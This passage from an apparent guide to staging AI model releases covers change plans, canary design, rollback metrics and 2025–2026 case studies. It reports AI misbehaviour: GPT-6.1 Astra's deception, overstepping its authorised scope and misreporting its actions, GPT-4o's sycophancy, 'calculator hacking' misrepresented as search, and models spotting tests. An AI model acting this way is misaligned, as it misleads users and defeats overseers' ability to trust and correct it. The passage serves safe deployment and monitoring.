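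Providers also have few agreed methods for the monitoring that the Act will require. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* contrasts this duty with the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, and concludes that no validated methods or agreed metrics exist. That slightly overstates the problem, since Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods "nascent". But their report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, catalogues problems rather than giving instructions. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

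### Writing a plan for an assistant

A company outside medicine can borrow the FDA's structure without the application. A plan for the travel company's booking assistant might look like this.

| Planned change | Who decides | What it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Updated hotel and flight information | Software, automatically | Format checks and a fixed set of questions with known answers |
| Retraining on customer feedback, by the same method and with the same type of data | Software within set limits, a person beyond them | Tests on conversations kept out of training, against both the current version and the original |
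| An edit to the system prompt | The product's manager | All behaviour tests, on every model in use |
| A new underlying model | The product's manager and a reviewer who did not work on the update | All behaviour tests, then a staged rollout |
| Permission to spend customers' money | Senior managers, as for a new product | A new risk assessment and new tests |
| Advice on visas or fitness to fly | Senior managers, as for a new product | A new risk assessment and tests written with specialists |

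Many companies would let engineers edit a prompt without much ceremony, but the length limit in Claude Code is a good reason not to.

The company should treat any change missing from the list as a new product until someone has classified it. Otherwise, changes the plan doesn't cover would face the fewest restrictions.

The plan also has to cover changes that other companies make. When the provider retires the version that the travel company uses, the replacement is a new underlying model, even if the provider describes it as a minor improvement. If the company detects an unannounced change, it should pause its own rollouts and repeat the behaviour tests, because the earlier results may no longer hold. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a company in a regulated field may have to reassess the product or even notify the regulator if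 the tests show a significant shift.

Any engineer on call should be able to stop a rollout alone, but restarting it should take two people, one of whom did not work on the change. Stopping a good update by mistake usually delays it by a few days, while continuing a bad one can harm customers. Urgent security repairs are an exception because a delay leaves the weakness open, so the plan needs a faster route for them. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring finds an anomaly. A company can settle that before launch by writing down the person who will respond, their deputy and the first action to take.

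### Can a plan limit what a general-purpose assistant does?

A plan can control how a company changes its system, but it is harder to say whether it can also control the resulting behaviour of an assistant that people use for almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA took up part of this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This discussion paper, which is not guidance, invited comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

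The range of inputs is one reason for doubt. A manufacturer can specify the scans that a lung-disease model will receive and what counts as a correct diagnosis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, explains that generative devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and respond differently to similar prompts. A company could follow every step of its plan and still release a version that behaves badly on a task that nobody listed. New abilities are a related difficulty. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer needs permission before it can market the device for prediction, but people who use a chatbot can find a new ability by asking, whether or not the company advertises it.

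More testing helps only up to a point. Suppose testers draw 3,000 conversations at random from real use and find no serious failures. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost a thousand serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that people keep using the assistant in the same way.

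Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors' competence and then supervise them, rather than approving everything they say in advance. The FDA's paper explores a similar "competency assessment" for AI, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. A change plan could require every new version to pass the same assessment, regardless of how the company produced it.

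A company can also narrow the assistant's job. Zhou recommends that assistants in regulated software refuse or redirect questions outside their declared scope, and that testers check this directly. Permissions set a firmer limit, because a booking assistant with no access to payments cannot spend a customer's money even if an update makes it behave unexpectedly.

The case for plans is strong when the system's job is narrow or the main danger is what it can do to other systems. The case is weaker for open conversation, where the words themselves can do harm, as when a chatbot encourages a delusion. For a general-purpose assistant, a plan can rule out some actions and keep tested behaviours within limits, but the company has to rely on monitoring after release for everything else.

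The FDA is considering a similar approach in medicine. It may tolerate more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Katten adds that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The 26 questions in the FDA's paper, which Lenz summarises in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), also cover master files on foundation models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself. The FDA has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

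If the FDA continues to hold the device manufacturer responsible for a model that another company can change, the manufacturer's change plan would depend on its contract with the model's provider. That contract should guarantee advance notice of changes and continued access to the old version while the manufacturer tests the new one.

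## Choosing who gets the new version, and for how long

A new version that has passed the tests in the change plan can go through seven stages: replayed past conversations, shadow traffic, staff, volunteer testers, a small random share of users, larger shares, and everyone. Users don't see its answers in the first two. A bad version generally does more damage the further it gets, so each stage should test for faults that earlier stages could not reveal.

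### Replay and shadow traffic

In a replay, engineers take users' conversations with the old version, remove the last answer from each and have the new version write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identify the user. Another model grades the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad answers to forecast how the model will behave after release.

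*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checked these forecasts against real use of four GPT-5 models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. However, for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

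Replay also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all the conversations in some traditional tests. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service with a million conversations of ten messages each per day, a failure at that rate would happen 50 times a day.

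With shadow traffic, the new version receives copies of requests as they arrive. The old version answers the user, and the software discards the new version's answer or saves it for comparison. This tests the new version on current questions and under real load, so it can reveal slow responses and faults in the serving software. It might catch a problem like Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, which appeared only with certain batch sizes.

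If a customer asks the travel company's assistant to book a flight, the shadow version must not book a second one. Engineers can block such actions or simulate the tools, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' coding sessions. Google warns about shared caches, which store recent results for reuse. If the old version has just fetched the same data, the new version will look faster than it is.

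Neither method shows how a user would react to the new version's answers. Suppose a user writes that his colleagues are plotting against him. The old version asks what happened, while the new one agrees with him. The user sees only the old version's question and answers it, so the new version's second reply continues a sensible conversation that it did not produce. In a real conversation, the new version's agreement might have made him more certain, and his certainty might have drawn stronger agreement from the model. Shadow traffic cannot show this escalation, however many turns it copies.

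In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But their graders judged only the last reply, so this is weak evidence about faults that build up gradually. Engineers can have a second model play the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their audit of ChatGPT, but its reactions may not match a person's.

### Staff and volunteers

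Staff are the first people to have whole conversations with the new version. They can describe a problem precisely, and the company can withdraw their access within minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

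A model that can act on its own can also do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. The staff stage therefore needs limits on the model's permissions and a way to stop it.

Staff at an AI company are also unusual users. They know how to phrase a request, and few of them will use the work assistant to help with a child's homework or ask about a frightening diagnosis. They may even be using a different build from the public, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

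Volunteer testers bring more varied tasks, devices and languages. They tend to be enthusiasts, though, and may forgive faults that would drive other people away. If the company compares them with everyone else, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the new version or from the kind of person who volunteers. It can avoid this by giving the new version to a random half of the volunteers and comparing the two halves, although the results still describe only people who volunteer.

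### Assigning by request, conversation, user or organisation

After the volunteers, the company chooses people at random. It first has to decide what it is assigning, because a 5% canary can mean 5% of requests, conversations, users or organisations.

Assigning each request separately suits a service that answers isolated questions, such as a translation box. It works badly for conversations. If the new version answers a random 5% of requests, the chance that it writes at least one reply in a twenty-reply conversation is

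1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Most long conversations would therefore contain some of its text, and almost none would show what it does over twenty turns.

Assigning by conversation solves this, unless the assistant has memory. A user with 30 conversations a month has a 79% chance of getting the new version at least once, and any false note the new version saves will affect later conversations with the old one. For an assistant with memory, the user is normally the smallest sensible unit to assign. When colleagues share documents or a common memory, the company should assign their whole organisation to the same version. This leaves far fewer independent units to compare, so the test needs more time or a larger share of customers.

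Users should stay in the same group for the whole rollout. A common method is to use each user's account name and the rollout's name to calculate a number from 0 to 99. Users with numbers below 5 get the new version, and raising the limit to 25 adds users without moving anyone back to the old version. Including the rollout's name gives users a new number for each rollout; otherwise, the same 5% would try every risky release.

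The company should also keep counting people who stop using the assistant. If the new version annoys a tenth of its users so much that they leave, the average rating among those who remain may go up.

### Making the comparison fair

A random sample can still be unrepresentative if it covers the wrong hours or products. Google advises making a canary large and long enough to receive a realistic mix of requests, and notes that performance faults typically appear under heavy load. A general-purpose assistant receives more varied requests than most services, so its canary needs more traffic. A canary that runs from Tuesday to Thursday on the English-language website provides little evidence about weekend use, the phone app or conversations in Hindi. The company should compare the make-up of the canary with that of all its users before relying on the result.

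It should also compare the canary with a control running at the same time. Take the chatbot from earlier that gives bad answers to 1% of work questions and 5% of personal ones. At weekends, 70% of its questions are personal, so 3.8% of its answers are bad. On weekdays, half are personal, so 3% of its answers are bad. On Monday, the company replaces the chatbot with a version that gives bad answers to 6% of personal questions and is otherwise unchanged. The overall rate on Monday is 3.5%, which looks like an improvement on the weekend. A control running on Monday would have had a rate of 3%, showing that the new version is worse.

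A before-and-after comparison may reveal a completely broken release sooner than a small canary would, because all the traffic goes through the new version. But Google points out that recovery can still take about as long, and that every user is affected in the meantime.

Running two canaries at once can also confuse the comparison, since some users may get both changes. Google strongly advises running only one at a time. Another mistake is to use a measure that covers a longer period than the canary. For example, a count of complaints over the past seven days, taken at the end of a two-day canary, includes five days when everyone was using the old version.

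### When the canary changes the control

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may not remain independent. Suppose a company's assistant writes meeting summaries and later answers questions from them. The old version gets the deadline wrong in 1% of summaries, and the new one in 4%. The company gives the new version to 5% of its employees, who write 5% of the summaries. Everyone's assistant reads the same collection, in which the share of wrong deadlines is now

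0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15%.

Employees in both groups have the same 1.15% chance of getting a wrong answer when they ask when something is due. If the company extends the new version to half its employees, that chance rises to 2.5% in both groups. Comparing the groups would therefore show no difference at any stage, even as the answers got worse. Assigning whole companies to one version or the other would show an error rate of 4% with the new version and 1% with the old. Checking the error rate against an absolute target would also reveal the rise, but not its cause.

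A memory that several people share, such as a family profile, can carry errors between the groups in the same way. Pooled training data can also carry them, though more slowly, if the company retrains the old version partly on canary users' reactions. The difference between the groups may then shrink because the old version is becoming more like the new one. To prevent this, the company can label every conversation with the version that produced it and keep canary conversations out of the old version's training data until the rollout ends.

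A small canary would rarely reveal faults that occur only when two agents running the new version interact. If 1% of agents run the new version and agents meet at random, only about 1 encounter in 10,000 is between two new ones. At 10% it is 1 in 100, and after full release it is every encounter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli warns that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they behave together, and that group size can change the outcome. Engineers should therefore test groups of new agents in a closed environment first.

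### A schedule for a million conversations a day

The number of people a rollout can harm depends on four things:

harmed conversations = conversations per day × share on the new version × days × failure rate.

The schedule below shows illustrative stages for releasing a new underlying model in an assistant with a million conversations a day. The last column assumes that the new version causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and that nobody notices before the stage ends.

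| Stage | Length | Conversations users have with the new version | Harmed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 200,000 past conversations | 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow traffic, copying 5% | 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| Staff, 2,000 conversations a day | 5 days | 10,000 | 10 |
| Volunteers, 5,000 conversations a day | 7 days | 35,000 | 35 |
| Random 1% of users | 2 days | 20,000 | 20 |
| Random 5% | 7 days | 350,000 | 350 |
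| Random 25% | 7 days | 1,750,000 | 1,750 |
| Everyone except 1% | Each day | 990,000 a day | 990 a day |

The third column also shows the maximum harm, which occurs if every conversation with the new version goes wrong. This maximum assumes the damage stays within the conversation, which is not true of an agent that can delete files or send emails.

The 1% stage is meant to catch faults that show quickly. Google recommends starting with a small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, then using subtler measures once the group is larger. If engineers stop an obviously broken version within an hour, about 420 conversations are affected, compared with about 4,200 at 10%. Each later stage lasts a week so that it covers every day of the week.

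The 25% stage accounts for about four fifths of the exposure before full release. It can reveal failures too rare to appear at 5%, and problems that depend on heavy load or on many people using the new version at once. A company that expects none of these could shorten this stage.

The whole schedule takes 31 days, which is too long for a prompt edit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends releasing prompt changes to 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the assistant above, that means 50,000 to 200,000 conversations, with 50 to 200 of them harmed at the same failure rate. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, also suggests about 10%, with automatic rollback, but does not say how long to wait. Both are rules of thumb, since neither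 paper measured how many faults such a canary catches or misses.

A 48-hour window is reasonable for catching broken formatting, slow answers and obvious errors, but it is much too short for detecting changes in how people rely on an assistant. If people who use the assistant once a week are spread evenly across the days, only two in seven will use it during the window, and each will use it only once, which is not enough to become dependent on a new version.

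Even daily users may change their behavior too slowly for a short canary to detect. Suppose a warmer version leads people to spend more time talking to it, with the increase growing evenly to 20 minutes a day after eight weeks. At the end of the second day, the increase would be about 43 seconds. Programmers may also stop checking the assistant's code because it has been right for a month. The new version may then pass its canary while people are still checking and cause harm after they stop.

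In the last row of the table, therefore, 1% of users, chosen at random, stay on the old version after everyone else has moved. This hold-back group gives the company a concurrent control for months instead of days. Keeping the old version running costs money, and a business that rents its model can do so only while the provider still offers that version. If the new version fixes a danger in the old one, the company should move the hold-back group to it as well.

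### How OpenAI and Anthropic staged their models in 2026

For the most capable models, the important decisions come before the model is released to a random share of users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three phases. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

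In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, and without step-by-step human direction, the model could find unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them. This finding required stronger safeguards. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release began in phases on September 3.

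The capability check is meant to catch a danger that a random canary contains poorly. A 1% canary in a service with ten million users includes 100,000 people, and one skilled attacker among them could do enormous damage. Reducing the canary to 0.1% makes it less likely to include an attacker but does not limit the damage an attacker could do.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse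 than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Here the old model was the control, in tests rather than in live use. Tests were probably the better place to find the problem, because a user who reads that a job is finished may rate the answer highly and never discover that the model skipped half the work. A canary judged by ratings could therefore have passed.

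OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than two months later, on November 17. A replacement will face situations its developers did not have in mind when they fixed the earlier faults. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily solve it. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of the release decision.

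Anthropic has introduced a different kind of gate, which restricts what a new model may do rather than who may use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. The wait, which Anthropic is treating as an experiment, gives staff time to find faults before they use the model to help build its successors, where its mistakes could remain after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Two weeks may be too short for a subtle fault, since Anthropic took 15 days to fix the idle-session bug in Claude Code.

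## Choosing behavioural metrics that can trigger a rollback

Site reliability engineering (SRE) teams use triggers to automate much of the decision whether to continue a rollout. A trigger is a metric with a threshold, and crossing the threshold makes the software stop the rollout or start a rollback. For a web service, the obvious metrics are the share of requests that fail and the time a reply takes. An AI assistant needs those too, but a reply that tells someone to stop taking their medication can arrive quickly and without an error code, so the company also has to measure what the assistant says and does.

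Google advises engineers to rank possible metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and to use only the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". Engineers have to define acceptable behaviour for each metric and keep reviewing that definition as the service changes. A definition that is too loose lets bad releases through, while one that is too strict causes so many false alarms that operators start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

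### Six tests for a trigger

For an AI system, a metric should pass six tests before a company lets it start a rollback automatically.

- It indicates real harm. Google's counterexample is processor use, which can rise without affecting anyone.
- Engineers can attribute a change in it to the new version. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations on which users of Anthropic's Claude had sent feedback. Between late 2024 and late 2025, more of these conversations showed signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. New models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who sends feedback.
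- The evidence arrives before the rollout moves on. A survey of how lonely users feel after six months cannot stop a one-week canary.
- It has a stable baseline. If the old version's figure often moves by a fifth from one day to the next, a similar movement in the new version means little.
- Everyone knows in advance which direction is bad. More failed requests are always worse, whereas longer answers may be better or worse.
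- Training has not pushed the model to raise it. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the training worked.

Developers may have trained an AI system to improve the same metric they use to trigger a rollback. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because developers don't train a web server to report fewer errors. The problem was one of the main reasons OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 that it had to withdraw within days.

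### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers update such a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

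The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, and here it also included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse.

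#### Good results and uneasy testers

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day when they used it.

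OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts, also generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly precise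 warning.

When testers' impressions conflicted with the quantitative results, OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

#### From release to rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and reached everyone on April 25. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon complained that it was absurdly flattering. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

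OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

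#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and block the launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, improve its A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Some updates would go through an extra "alpha" stage with volunteers. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

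### Why an automatic trigger would have approved the release

Suppose OpenAI had left the decision to software that stopped the rollout if test scores, user ratings, preferences or daily return rates fell below those of the old version. HH did well on the tests, and users preferred it and returned more often, so the software would have continued the rollout. A stricter threshold, such as a fall of 0.1 points instead of 1 point, would not have helped because the metrics were rising. The software also would not have used the judgement of the testers, who were the only people in the process to notice a problem.

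User ratings would be a poor rollback trigger for rare harms even if every harmed user complained. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. If a new version doubled that rate, and every additional user affected pressed thumbs-down, the share of conversations with a thumbs-down would rise by less than 0.08 percentage points. In fact, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

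The A/B test was also limited because it compared HH with the old version, GG, which was already sycophantic. At best, it could have revealed how much worse HH was. A fixed limit on sycophancy might have stopped both versions, which is a good reason to follow Google's advice and use absolute targets as well as a control.

A slower rollout would probably have reduced the harm, even with the same metrics. With 500 million weekly users, a 5% stage would have included about 25 million people, probably enough to produce the public complaints that eventually persuaded OpenAI to roll the update back. But someone would still have had to read those complaints and act on them even though the metrics looked good.

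### When the metric is also the reward

User ratings reflect several qualities at once. As a rough model, suppose that

rating = usefulness + flattery,

where "flattery" is the extra credit an answer gets for pleasing the user. Before anyone trains on ratings, most of the differences between answers may come from usefulness, so ratings are a reasonable guide. Training then makes whatever raises the rating more common, and it may be easier for a model to agree with people than to give them better answers. If the average rating rises from 7 to 8 after such training, the rating alone cannot show how much of the extra point is usefulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in these terms, as a way of exploiting evaluators' quirks to look better without improving the answers.

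A company can cause the same problem without training on the metric. If it tests several versions and releases the one that users return to most, it is selecting for anything that makes people return, including flattery. This selection also tends to overstate the winner's return rate. Suppose five versions are equally good, and chance shifts each measured return rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the winner will look about 0.58 points better than it is. A fresh test of the winner would remove this overstatement, but not the selection for flattery.

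Using an AI judge in place of users does not necessarily help. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its score as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes scored an answer higher even though that answer was more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over a decision. A company that used this model for both training and monitoring could reward such answers in training and then fail to detect them in monitoring.

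A company needs some measures that play no part in training or in choosing between versions. It could use a classifier from a separate team, private test prompts, or ratings from people who do not know which version they are reading. This separation is harder to maintain when a model learns from its users every day, as Cursor's coding models do.

### Comparing the candidates

The table compares eleven possible metrics. It assumes the company has a random canary, a control running at the same time, and a record of which version produced each answer.

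| Metric | Indicates harm | Attributable | In time | Stable baseline | Known bad direction | Separate from training | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only for thumbs-down | Often not | Alert on thumbs-down; ignore gains in thumbs-up |
| Continued use | No | Yes | Slowly | Partly | No | Often not | Leave out |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Often not | Alert |
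| Refusal rate | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by type of request | Often not | Alert |
| Answer length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Often not | Leave out, except for diagnosis |
| Tool-call patterns | For forbidden actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | For forbidden actions | Mostly | Roll back on forbidden actions; otherwise alert |
| Classifier-scored sycophancy or harmful advice | If people have checked the classifier | Yes | Depends how rare the harm is | If the classifier stays the same | Yes | Only by design | Roll back on serious harm; pause and alert on sycophancy |
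| Fixed test prompts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Until scores approach 100% | Yes | Only by design | Roll back on serious safety failures |
| Disagreement with the old version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Alert |
| User reports | Often | Partly | Sometimes late | No | Mostly | Mostly | Alert |
| Expert impressions | Often | In blind comparisons | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | Let a person block the release |

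#### Ratings and continued use

The best experimental evidence on ratings comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be wrong, then read an AI's answer that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

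In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Those who used the sycophantic model to discuss a conflict of their own rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the other model, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Judging a canary release by user ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it did more harm.

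A typical update may not produce effects of this size. In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison model to treat participants' behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it compared approval with disapproval. A more balanced assistant might have received ratings closer to those of the flattering one.

Ratings can also miss an improvement in safety. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, and found no meaningful difference in how much users liked the answers with and without them. If a later update accidentally removed the feature, ratings would probably not reveal it. A rise in thumbs-down ratings is still worth a person's attention because it usually means something has gone wrong, but a rise in thumbs-up ratings should never override another warning.

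Continued use is a weaker measure of harm. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return to ChatGPT because returning shows that it is useful. That is partly true, but people also return to things that are bad for them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Even so, the finding makes a rise in use hard to interpret.

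Companies also have a commercial reason to welcome the rise. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a safer default model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Companies should not use a metric as evidence of safety when their managers are trying to raise it for business reasons.

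#### Follow-ups, refusals and answer length

A dissatisfied follow-up is a message such as "That's not what I asked", or the same question in different words. A rise in these messages can reveal a drop in quality within hours, and tracking them does not depend on users pressing a feedback button. However, this metric catches only the mistakes that users recognise. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which people had acted on a false belief that Claude had supported, and most of them still held the belief, so they would have seen no reason to complain.

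The refusal rate may fall because the assistant has stopped rejecting harmless questions or because it has started helping with dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, which replaces some outright refusals with answers that are as helpful as safety rules allow. A successful update of this kind lowers the refusal rate. Engineers can make the metric more useful by counting refusals of harmless and dangerous requests separately, since a rise in the first or a fall in the second is a bad sign.

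A rise or fall in a metric like answer length isn't bad in itself and is weak evidence of harm, but it can help engineers find an unintended change. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It also reduced a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and didn't restore it until February 4, 25 days later. A chart of thinking time at each setting would have shown the drop on the first day, and engineers could then have checked it against the list of planned changes.

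#### Tool calls

The travel company can log every action its assistant takes through tools, including bookings, payments and emails. It can also define in advance which actions the assistant must never take, such as charging a card without the customer's confirmation. Software can check the log for these actions without judging the tone of a conversation. An unauthorised charge is harmful, the baseline should be zero, and any increase is clearly bad, so one verified case should trigger an automatic rollback. The payment system should also refuse such charges, because the trigger acts only after the first one has occurred.

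*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, recommends using records of this kind alongside the final result in release decisions. An agent can complete a task and still break a rule on the way. Other changes in tool use are more ambiguous. If the assistant starts making twice as many searches per question, it may be checking its facts more carefully or it may be stuck in a loop, so a person should check which.

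#### Classifier scores

A classifier here is usually another language model that checks conversations for behaviours such as sycophancy or harmful advice. It measures the behaviour directly and can process far more conversations than people could.

Sharma and colleagues show how to do this at scale. They used a cheap model to remove conversations with little relevance, then had a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the rest on four levels from none to severe. When they compared its grades with people's, more than 95% were within one level. This standard is lenient, since two graders choosing levels at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. It also treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, although a rollback trigger might depend on that difference.

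Rare harms take time to detect. At the measured rate of 0.076% for severe risks of distorting reality, the 20,000 conversations in the 1% stage of the earlier rollout schedule would contain about 15 cases, and the 350,000 in the 5% stage would contain about 266. A modest increase would therefore become visible only in the 5% stage, and only if the company graded most of the conversations.

According to *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI rolled back an update to its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deployment. Automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags, which a classifier puts on possible policy violations. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, so engineers who watched only answer length might have considered it a success.

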